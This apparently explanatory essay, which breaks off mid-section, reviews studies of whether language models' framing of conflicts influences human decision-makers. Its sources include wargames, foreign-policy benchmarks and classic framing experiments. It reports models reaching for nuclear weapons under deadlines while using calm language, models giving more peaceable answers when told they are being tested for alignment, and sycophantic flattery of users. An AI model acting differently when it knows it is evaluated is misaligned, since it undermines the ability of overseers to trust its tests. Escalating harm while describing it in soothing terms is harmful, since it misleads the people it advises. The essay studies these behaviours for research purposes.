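# Do AI advisors' framing habits change how human decision-makers think about conflict?

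## What is a framing habit, and how could it reach a decision about conflict?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise people on diplomacy, bargaining and private quarrels. When a model answers a question about a conflict, it usually describes the situation as well as listing options, and that description can influence a decision before anyone has compared the options. Communication researchers and psychologists call this framing, and they have studied it for decades in news coverage and opinion polls. A framing habit is a model's tendency to use the same kind of frame across many problems without being told to. It is an open question whether people who consult a model pick up its framing habit, and whether this affects what they decide.

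In an invented border crisis, two neighbouring states dispute a river valley, and their armies do not share patrol schedules. One night a patrol from the eastern state walks 400 metres past the line that the western state recognises. Western guards fire warning shots and hit nobody. The western government rings the military hotline, but nobody answers for six hours. By morning the eastern army has moved two battalions to within 30 kilometres of the river. The patrol's crossing is the third such crossing in a year, and spring floods have washed away most of the boundary markers.

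One advisor calls this a coordination failure. The markers are gone, the two armies patrol the same ground without telling each other when, and the hotline failed on the night both sides needed it. The options that come to mind are repairs, such as marking the line again, exchanging patrol schedules, staffing the phone and pulling both forces back a little. A second advisor calls it a test of resolve. This is the third crossing in a year, and the battalions moved while the phone rang. The obvious options are then to reinforce the guard posts, issue a public warning and call an ally.

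Neither advisor has lied, but a reader of only the coordination account would need some effort to think of calling an ally, and a reader of only the resolve account would be unlikely to start with fence posts and paint. The coordination account is an example of stability framing, which describes a conflict mainly as a matter of keeping order, coordinating and lowering risk. Models tend to favour this framing when asked about international crises. The resolve account is an example of adversarial framing, which describes a conflict mainly as a contest with an opponent to deter, outbargain or defeat.

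### Frames, habits and uptake

A frame is a way of describing a problem that makes some features, causes and remedies stand out over others. The definition goes back to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which lists four functions of a frame: defining the problem, diagnosing its causes, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. The two accounts of the border crisis differ on all four, including whether anyone is to blame.

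A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. Politicians and journalists disagreed over whether to respond to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with war soon or with sanctions and probably war later. The debate left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because the news gave that option almost no space, it won few supporters, and nobody in power felt pressure to add it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own settled ideas to what they read.

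Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing describes the same outcomes in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the border crisis, an advisor could speak of "a 90 percent chance that the next patrol passes without shooting" or "a 10 percent chance of a firefight." Emphasis framing stresses different but true considerations, such as the risk of war or the need to deter, as the coordination and resolve accounts do. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) describes a review in which about nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. Brugman also separates generic frames, which fit almost any issue, from frames tied to a single issue. A framing habit has to be generic, like talk of order and lowered risk, which an advisor could use about a border, a trade dispute or a strike.

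A framing habit can come from the training material without anyone choosing it. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave an example in WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 NPR story. When the lab's researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, it treated deterrence as police work and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen's remedy was to train such systems on peace treaties and diplomatic cables, because there is more celebrity gossip and cat video content available than discussion of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Newer models are unlikely to repeat that mistake, but a less absurd association would be much harder to notice.

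A framing habit is different from an instructed lean, which is a bias that experimenters give a model through its instructions to measure the effect on users. Nearly all the experiments on people use instructed leans.

The last term, uptake, means that the user adopts the advisor's frame in his or her own words and reasons. This assumes that a frame can be in the user's thinking as well as in the advisor's text. One of the rival definitions of "frame" collected by Druckman (2001) describes the first kind. It comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who define a "decision frame" as the decision-maker's own conception of the possible acts, their outcomes and the contingencies that link them. Uptake is different from following a recommendation, as a minister does by ordering new boundary markers because the model ranked that option first. If the minister instead tells the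 cabinet that two armies lost track of each other, he or she has taken up a frame, but might still send the battalions.

### What framing is not

Framing is easiest to distinguish from false information. If an advisor falsely claims that the eastern patrol opened fire, a fact-checker can correct the claim. Neither account of the border crisis contains a factual error to correct, which is part of why framing is hard to police.

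Recommendations are trickier because a frame often implies one. Brugman reports an argument by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that even the choice between logically equivalent wordings conveys information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, gives listeners a hint about the speaker's own view. A user might pick up the same sort of hint from a model and act on the recommendation they infer, without seeing the conflict differently.

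Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) has this in mind in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* when she warns of AI handing leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Sycophancy differs from a framing habit because it depends on the user's views. If a hawkish minister and a dovish one each ask about the river valley, a sycophantic model describes the situation to the hawk as a test of resolve and to the dove as a coordination failure. A model with a strong stability habit describes it to both as a coordination failure.

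A flattering answer doesn't necessarily push people further toward what they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, in which participants received AI advice. The model used agreeable language and favoured considerations that supported each person's first leaning. On average the advice still moved people away from that leaning, apparently because it was informative, though making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to predict what its users will do.

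### Who consults these models

The US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years and expanded StateChat, its in-house chatbot, from an early trial to department-wide use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. A July 2026 departmental playbook sets out the chatbot's expansion across diplomatic posts, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026). These figures measure how many officials have access to a model, but not how many have asked it about a crisis, and much diplomatic use is routine. Foreign ministries began with chores such as speech-writing, WBGO's story noted, though by 2025 Britain was also working on AI to plan negotiation scenarios.

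Jensen's lab went further and, with Pentagon funding, built a program to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine. The researchers trained it on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. They designed it to look for areas of agreement, so its emphasis on agreement isn't a framing habit.

The most direct account of a negotiator using AI comes from Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, who told journalists on November 27, 2026 that AI helps in preparing for international talks. He said a user can ask it what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ reported the remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), including his caution that a human must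 always check the result. In *Представитель путина заявил, что обсуждает детали мирного соглашения с Украиной* (2026), the Ukrainian agency УНН took him to be talking about the Ukraine peace agreement, but ПРАЙМ's report does not mention Ukraine. It is also unclear which model Dmitriev uses, which matters because models may differ in their framing habits. He praised Russian models, but the outlet АПН pointed out in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

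People also take private quarrels to chatbots. АПН's report quotes Yuri Zinchenko, dean of psychology at Moscow State University, who says teenagers use AI to word their apologies and declarations of love.

### From a habit to a decision

For a framing habit to alter what someone does about a conflict, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The model has a habit. Without instructions, it describes many different conflicts in the same kind of terms.
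2. The habit survives contact with the user's own wording.
3. The user takes up the frame.
4. The frame changes the choice.
5. The change survives colleagues, rival advice and time.

If any link fails, the effect stops. A model that only mirrors the question has no framing habit to pass on. A user may skim past the description and read only the recommendation. Or the user may come to see the valley as a coordination problem but send the battalions anyway because the treaty with an ally requires it. Even if each link is fairly likely to hold, all five together may not be. If, for illustration, each link held in 70 percent of the cases in which the earlier links had held, all five would hold in 0.7⁵ of cases, or about 17 percent.

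Dmitriev's example shows why the user's wording should be treated as a separate link. A request to make a draft reflect Russia's position already contains a frame, and models respond to such cues. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24,070 scenarios in medicine, law, moral dilemmas and conflicting personal duties. They rewrote the scenarios to favour the option the model had first rejected, without changing the facts. The models changed their decisions 28.6 percent of the time on average. None of the scenarios concerned foreign policy and the main results come from small open models, so the figure will not transfer. Still, the result makes it plausible that a user who writes of "provocation" will get an answer about provocation, whatever the model would have written unprompted.

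The last step from an AI's framing to a decision involves other people. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought together technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts wanted to know how the system worked before they would trust it, and they treated it as "just another voice", weighing its proposals against those of the other participants. But one expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger in the room, and Chivvis and Kavanagh worried that a group that trusted the AI too much might converge on its view. One workshop is not enough to establish which happens more often.

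### How an experiment isolates framing

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether the coordination account of the border crisis makes people less willing to send troops. Everyone first reads the same list of facts and states, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they support sending them. The researcher then assigns each person at random to one of three groups, so that only chance separates the hawks in one group from the hawks in another. All three receive the same recommendation from an AI advisor. One group gets it with a stability framing and one with an adversarial framing, while the control group gets it in language as flat as the researcher can manage. Then everyone answers again. The effect of a frame is a difference between two changes:

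effect = (after − before, framed group) − (after − before, control group)

If support falls from 50 to 42 in the stability group and from 50 to 47 in the control group, the frame accounts for five of the eight points. The other three come from the recommendation or from reconsidering the choice. The researcher also measures uptake by asking people to explain their choice in their own words and checking whose terms they use.

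Hwang and colleagues' results show how a study without a good control can mistake instability for a framing effect. Plain paraphrase, with no frame at all, flipped their three main models' decisions in 11.3 to 18.5 percent of cases. Vivid wording flipped 8.6 to 17.4 percent, so most of its apparent effect was instability. Wording that appealed to different values had a larger effect than paraphrase, flipping 36.3 to 47.2 percent of decisions against 18.0 to 21.5 percent for paraphrase in that comparison.

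Holding the facts constant is difficult. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that emphasis framing changes the content of a message and so overlaps with ordinary persuasion. If only one group learns about the missing boundary markers, that group may change its mind because of the new information. Giving everyone the full list of facts beforehand removes most of this problem, though the advisor's text still reminds people of some facts and not others. Stating the recommendation outright in every group reduces the influence of the leaked hints that Sher and McKenzie describe, because people have less to guess.

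A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the experimenter wants. Someone who rates their support for troops, reads a paragraph about calm and coordination, and then answers the same question again may well guess the study's purpose and give the answer that seems wanted. Subtracting the control group's change does not remove this effect, because that group also answers twice but sees no slanted paragraph that could reveal the purpose. Researchers can try to reduce the effect by disguising the study's purpose with other tasks, attaching real stakes to the choice, or testing participants again a week later with a different crisis.

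A last difficulty is that when a model is instructed to lean one way, the experimenter decides how strong the bias is and can order the model to keep it up whatever the user types. Such an experiment can show that people adopt a frame and choose differently because of it, but it doesn't test the first two links, and an ordinary model's habit may be much weaker than the instructed bias. To test the habit itself, a researcher would have to let people ask their own questions of a model without such instructions, and give a control group the same answers with the habitual framing edited out.

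## Do AI models describe conflict in terms of stability and coordination?

The idea that language models favour stability framing rests mainly on one study. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) ran six models through crisis simulations written for students and counted the kinds of reasons the models gave for their choices. They concluded that all six explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and lower risk, with little adversarial reasoning. The models probably share a way of talking about conflict, but the study's main category combines deterrence with de-escalation, so the study is weaker evidence of peaceful language than its conclusion suggests. The models' language also predicts their choices poorly.

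### Six models in a classroom exercise

Instructors ran the simulations as teaching exercises for graduate students at American universities, in partnership with the New Lines Institute, a think tank. Three dealt with international tension: the Middle East in autumn 2025, the US–China trade war and Taiwan, and a dispute between the United States and Europe over Greenland. The fourth dealt with a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one government or organisation. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Each option had a severity rating on a six-level scale from low to extreme. The class then heard and discussed the results, and the groups chose again, except in the wildfire exercise, which had only one round.

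The researchers gave the same briefings and menus of options to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, and asked for a reason with each choice. They didn't tell the models to be tough or conciliatory, so any pattern in the reasons could be a framing habit. But the prompt told each model to act as an experienced intelligence analyst at a big think tank. People in that job often write about stability, so part of the pattern may come from the role.

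The prompt also asked each model to decide for every government in the simulation, including both Taiwan and China, and to submit both rounds in a single answer. Each model therefore made its second-round decisions before the first-round results were announced. Students playing Taiwan decided only for Taiwan, and they knew the first-round results before they chose again.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then read every explanation and gave it one or two primary frames and up to four secondary ones from a list of eleven. People who knew the simulations looked over a subset of the labels. That was a qualitative check, which doesn't tell us how often a human coder would have agreed with GPT-4o. Three primary frames did most of the work:

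| Frame | What the labelling instructions put in it | The study's grouping | Share of primary frames, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability and de-escalation | Avoiding escalation, restraint, deterrence, signals to adversaries, balance of power | Strategic | 34–38% |
| Economic and resource logic | Costs, markets, supply chains, incentives | Strategic | 17–21% |
| Multilateralism and cooperation | Alliances, coordination, institutions, burden-sharing | Cooperative | 12–16% |

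The remaining frames were rarer, with appeals to humanitarian need and to democratic values, for instance, each staying below 10 percent. Use of the stability frame looks like a habit because it varied little across models from six developers. Grok used it most, but only by about four percentage points over the model that used it least.

### What the stability label covers

Suppose a model explains a naval deployment by saying, "We are sending destroyers to the strait so that Beijing knows an attack would fail." Under the labelling instructions, this counts as stability framing because it is about deterrence and sends a signal to an adversary. An explanation of a withdrawal, such as "We are pulling our destroyers back so that nobody fires by mistake," also counts as stability framing. Most people would call the first explanation adversarial framing and the second stability framing, but the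 count includes both in the same category.

The overlap arises because Solopova and colleagues built their list from theories of international relations, and the realist tradition treats deterrence as one of the main ways to keep a situation stable. The category would be fine for a different purpose. But the list has no frame for treating the other side as an opponent to be beaten, so a finding that models rarely reason that way results partly from the list itself. The closest frame is reputation and signalling, which covers credibility and "sending a message". It was fairly common as a secondary frame, at 17 to 22 percent for Claude and Mistral.

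The study's own grouping of frames makes the conclusion harder to accept. In its table, stability is listed under strategic and deterrence-oriented reasoning, not cooperation. For every model, the stability and economic frames together make up at least 51 percent of the primary frames, so most primary frames were strategic. The most common secondary frames were risk and uncertainty, reputation, and domestic legitimacy, which the table also lists as strategic. Yet the researchers place all six models in the cooperative half of a chart that runs from cooperative to strategic, citing the dominance of "de-escalatory and multilateral frames". The way they normalised the scores may explain some of the mismatch, but their conclusion depends on counting stability as cooperative, which contradicts the table.

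ChatGPT, for example, is one of the two most cooperative models on the chart, but the words that researchers listed as distinctive of it included "maritime", "cyber" and "deterrence".

The study compares the models' choices with the students' choices, but it counts frames only in the models' explanations, so it lacks the human comparison that matters most. The students might well have given the same reasons, since governments of every kind defend sanctions and naval patrols as good for stability. Each model's frame shares also combine results from all the simulations, including a wildfire with no adversary.

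Without being told to, six models produced much the same mix of reasons, with a lot about stability, economic interest and partners, and little about law and humanitarian need. That is reasonable evidence that they share a habit of writing like policy analysts. But policy analysts can also use the language of stability to recommend coercive measures such as a blockade.

### Harsh choices in calm language

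If the language were a guide to the choices, the choices should have been mild, or at least stayed mild. Instead, every model in the classroom exercise chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The researchers measured the rise with a statistic called the rank-biserial correlation. Take one first-round choice and one second-round choice by the same model at random. Then:

r = P(second choice is more severe) − P(second choice is less severe)

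A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means the second choice is always harsher. Values ranged from 0.45 for Qwen to 0.76 for Mistral, which are large effects for a single round of play.

The students' choices also became more severe, so the exercise itself probably caused some of the escalation, for example if the second menu offered harsher options. But the students could react to the first round, while the models wrote both rounds at once, so the models' escalation can't have been a response to anything the other side did. They may instead have been following a story pattern in which a crisis gets worse before it gets better.

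The second round also weakens the study's claim that models approximate human decisions. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the second-round agreement was about what chance would produce.

The gap between words and actions also appears in individual models. Qwen was the other model at the cooperative end of the chart, and Claude used the multilateral frame more than most. Yet in their economic choices both leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures, while the students, ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards closer economic alignment with partners.

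Payne (2026) found a much starker gap in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Eight of the options involved conceding something, and in more than 300 turns no model picked one.

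The 95 percent figure is a share of games, and the rate for each player was lower. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 64 percent of its games and Claude in 86 percent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) leads with a different 95 percent, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and two of those came from a rule that randomly turned some moves into accidents.

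GPT-5.2 kept the same vocabulary even when its behaviour changed. In games without a deadline, it wrote about avoiding a spiral and mostly acted that way. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of those games and lost every one it played against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time. In one game, it ordered several nuclear strikes just before time ran out and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule then turned the strikes into a full nuclear exchange. Someone who read only the model's explanation would find the vocabulary of stability framing, with its references to limits, control and the prevention of something worse.

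Payne suspects that this comes from training in which human raters reward answers they judge helpful and harmless. Such training could teach a model to prefer diplomatic wording and to avoid escalation until the pressure becomes strong enough. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. If he is right, the preference for diplomatic wording would last longer under pressure than the avoidance of escalation.

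Models that are reluctant to start a war can still give more weight to their chance of winning than to civilian deaths. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts between low and high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was fairly low, at 21. But the probability of success affected the rating most for 17 of the 20 models, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for only three.

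Chupilkin's main result was that adding one sentence, which told the models he was testing their alignment with human values, lowered the average to 7 and made the prospect of winning matter much less. A model that recognises a test may give more peaceable answers than it would give a user, which could distort counts of frames. Solopova and colleagues' prompt openly described a simulation, so their counts could be off in the same way, though nobody has checked.

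### Advice by multiple choice

Payne's models played leaders, while *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put models in a role closer to an advisor's. Benjamin Jensen's team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) worked with the company Scale AI to write 400 short scenarios and ask seven models how a state should respond. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, and the disputed land holds key natural resources. The country can accept its neighbour's view that the treaty settles the matter, or rush troops into the area to get a better bargain. The team swapped real countries in and out of the scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

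The models differed widely in how often they recommended force. When the only choice was between force and no force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45 percent, according to CSIS's project website, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. When there was a third option, the small version of Llama still chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger version from the same developer.

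The models were much more alike on treaties and agreements. Each recommended the cooperative option to each of five major powers more than 75 percent of the time. In CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, Jensen and two co-authors describe this as a latent bias toward diplomacy and alliance-building. That sounds like stability framing applied to choices, but it didn't carry over to crises. Qwen2 72B was among the most cooperative models on agreements, but it was also among those that chose force most often, almost 45 percent of the time according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. A cooperative choice could also mean enforcing an agreement against a state that had broken it, which can be harsh.

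Models recommended force less often to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Three of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2, told the US and Britain to use force more than half the time, and no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern for intervening in other countries' affairs was similar. Some scenarios suited only some countries, but the results barely changed when Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the scenarios that all five shared. An American and a Russian official could therefore describe the same crisis to the same model and get different advice. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these differences.

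These models are now old. The version of the benchmark published in May 2026, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds only DeepSeek V3, which joined the more escalatory group. The closest thing to a rerun on newer models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team. It put 151 new scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked every question five times. Half the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state could do nothing forceful, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

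The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they threatened to do so fairly often. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference between them. Gemini had both the highest rate of no escalation (58 percent) and the highest rate of nuclear use (1.9 percent).

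The country pattern also changed. Averaged over the models, the nuclear rate was 31 percent when the state seeking advice was North Korea and about 10 percent when it was the United States, the lowest of the nine. China came just below Britain, and France was close to Russia. So it isn't a general rule that models urge restraint on China and Russia, though this doesn't refute the 2025 result, because threatening nuclear war is a different decision from sending troops to a border. Some of the variation may not be bias. In a sample of answers that the team read closely, a quarter of those written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

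Individual models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent it picked a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. In Solopova and colleagues' exercise, though, each model's phrasing stayed fairly uniform across the simulations. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that a user who asks the same question twice may get similar language but different recommendations.

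### Why the results disagree

The disagreement goes back to the first wargames with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases led to nuclear use.

Two other early games had much in common, but GPT-4 was more cautious than human experts in only one of them. Both games placed an American carrier group in a Taiwan Strait crisis in 2026. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution co-authored one study and created the scenario that the other team adapted.

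GPT-4 was cautious in a crisis game that George Mason University ran in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two US crisis committees, one made up of people and the other of GPT-4 playing every member. The human committee set red lines, imposed wide sanctions and launched cyber operations. GPT-4 proposed high-level talks and tried to keep the confrontation small, though late in the game it signalled that it might escalate. The team playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups in its game against GPT-4 and backed down against the humans. This is weak evidence that GPT-4's caution invited the attack, because it comes from a single game and the people playing China were Americans on the organisers' staff who had taken part in conversations during the human committee's meetings.

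*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger sample of 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate whole teams of players, including their discussions. For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action as often as the experts did. On the first move, the simulated teams were somewhat more willing to escalate than the human teams. But in discussion, the simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt insisted that they argue. The researchers called this a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. So the models already showed a version of the gap between agreeable talk and forceful action in 2024.

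The difference in GPT-4's behaviour is more likely to come from the task than from the model alone, and it can't come from the type of crisis. At George Mason, GPT-4 wrote its own recommendations and could include talks, evacuation plans and public messaging, while in the Hoover game it had to predict what a team of humans would pick from a list.

A fixed set of options can make a model look more aggressive than it would in open conversation. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but not when it had a third, the threat of force. The nuclear benchmark has a better example in its arms control scenarios, which offered only a choice between cooperating and not cooperating. Gemini and GLM refused to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" added. The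 eight models chose it in 14 of their 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options didn't allow.

Goals seem to matter even more. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright. Under these rules, a concession was close to a losing move. It is still striking that no model ever conceded, but this is evidence about players who are trying to win. In Solopova and colleagues' study, by contrast, each model ran every government at once, so it had no opponent to beat.

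League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried to reproduce the nuclear escalation and at first couldn't. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims and write their own moves. There were some demonstrations of nuclear weapons but no war. When they gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, there was still no war, and there were no demonstrations either. Then they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

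League and Dawson offer this as an alternative to the explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains a lot of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. They are cautious about it, because they ran each version only a few times and their setup differed from Payne's in two ways at once, with no assigned goals and no menu of moves. Still, the moves were free-form in all three versions, and that didn't prevent escalation once Red had something to win. The training text was presumably the same throughout, so it's hard to see how it could be the full explanation either.

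GPT-5.2's results are the clearest evidence that the setting matters, because the model appears in three of these studies. As an analyst running every government, it produced some of the most cooperative explanations. As a leader facing a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game. As an advisor on arms control, it recommended cooperation 56 percent of the time, making it one of the two most cooperative models. The chatbot and the developer interface may have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain the whole range. Answers also vary between models within each benchmark, and adding a deadline or a single sentence to the prompt can shift them.

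An official who asks a model about a border crisis usually gives it no list of options and no score to maximise. Models look most restrained in that setting, judging by the evidence from George Mason and the first two versions of League and Dawson's game, but it is also the setting with the least data. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a conflict-resolution organisation, has tested models as advisors on three real-world conflicts. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that none of six major systems reached the pass mark of 50 points, although they had improved in a year. IFIT graded the quality of the advice but did not count frames. The nuclear benchmark could help here, because every answer had to include a short rationale and the team has published all 380,560 responses. Researchers could label the frames in those rationales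 and compare them with the choices they accompanied. To find out whether the language is specific to models, they would also need experts to answer the same questions and explain their answers.

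## How far do frames change human judgments about conflict?

A model's framing habit can affect a decision only if the people who read its answers respond to frames. Decades of experiments show that people do, but the usual effect on opinions is moderate and shrinks when people also hear a rival frame. Political experiments have found almost no effect on behaviour. The effects in the famous demonstrations are much larger than average, so they are a poor guide to what an AI advisor could do. This evidence comes from texts that people wrote, and framing by a chatbot may work differently.

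### The 600-lives problem

The best-known framing experiment is about disease rather than war. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme.

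Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, a change of wording known as equivalence framing. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, while the other carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of these students chose the certain option.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each extra unit matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same goes for losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. In a 1992 paper the two psychologists fitted a formula to people's choices about money:

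v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Nobody should take these numbers literally for human lives, but they show how the reversal works.

| Description | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | v(200) = 106 | ⅓ × v(600) = 93 | Sure option |
| Lives lost | v(−400) = −439 | ⅔ × v(−600) = −418 | Gamble |

In this formula, saving 600 people is worth only 2.6 times as much as saving 200, not three times, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same flattening favours the gamble. Losing 600 people is only 1.43 times as bad as losing 400, not 1.5 times, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is less bad than losing 400 for certain. The multiplier of 2.25 makes no difference here because it applies to both options. The full theory also replaces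 probabilities with decision weights, which this calculation leaves out.

Some psychologists doubt that the two versions are equivalent. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found an effect, so the ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain it.

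### A leader who has already lost something

The reference point for gains and losses isn't always the present situation. Tversky and Kahneman describe a man at a racetrack who has lost $140 that afternoon and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. If he measures from his current position, he could win about $140 or lose $10. If he measures from when he arrived, the bet is a chance to break even instead of going home with a loss. Prospect theory predicts that he will take more risk in the second case, and long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

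A leader can be in the same position. Suppose that in the invented border crisis the eastern army has seized 40 square kilometres of the valley. The western government can accept the new line or counterattack. A successful counterattack recovers all 40, and a failed one loses another 40.

If the western leader measures gains and losses from the new line, the attack could gain 40 or lose 40. Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, so the attack is attractive only if its chance of success is above 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent. If the leader still measures from the old border, accepting the new line is a certain loss of 40, with a value of −58. Attacking would either bring the leader back to zero or leave a loss of 80, with a value of −106. If p is the chance of success, the leader will attack when (1 − p) × 106 is less than 58, which means p is above 46 percent. At even odds, only the leader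 who measures from the old border would attack. Casualties would raise both thresholds.

An advisor can suggest a reference point in a few words. "Restoring the border" points to the old line and "keeping the ceasefire" to the new one. Either phrase would fit stability framing, so a model that always uses that framing could make a leader more or less willing to fight, depending on which situation its advice presents as stable.

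The political scientist Rose McDermott applied this reasoning to a real decision in *Prospect Theory in International Relations* (1992). In April 1980, President Jimmy Carter sent a military mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran. It failed, and eight American servicemen died. McDermott argues that Carter saw the situation as a loss and took a large risk to get back to where he had been before the hostages were seized. The explanation fits, but a historian who already knows that a leader gambled can usually find something the leader felt he had lost. Jack Levy pointed out in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997) that the theory doesn't explain how people choose their reference points.

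Tversky and Kahneman's paper also reports that people value eliminating a risk more than reducing it, and that wording can make the same measure look like either. In an unpublished study that they cite, people found a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent more attractive when it was described as complete protection against one of two equally likely strains than as protection that worked half the time. The wording of advice about a military hotline could have a similar effect. If half the risk of a war came from accidents and half from deliberate attack, "this would eliminate accidental war" would probably appeal to a minister more than "this would halve the risk of war".

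### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

An AI advisor rarely gives the same odds in two wordings, so emphasis framing is closer to what it does. One experiment came close to testing stability framing against adversarial framing by changing only the name of a game.

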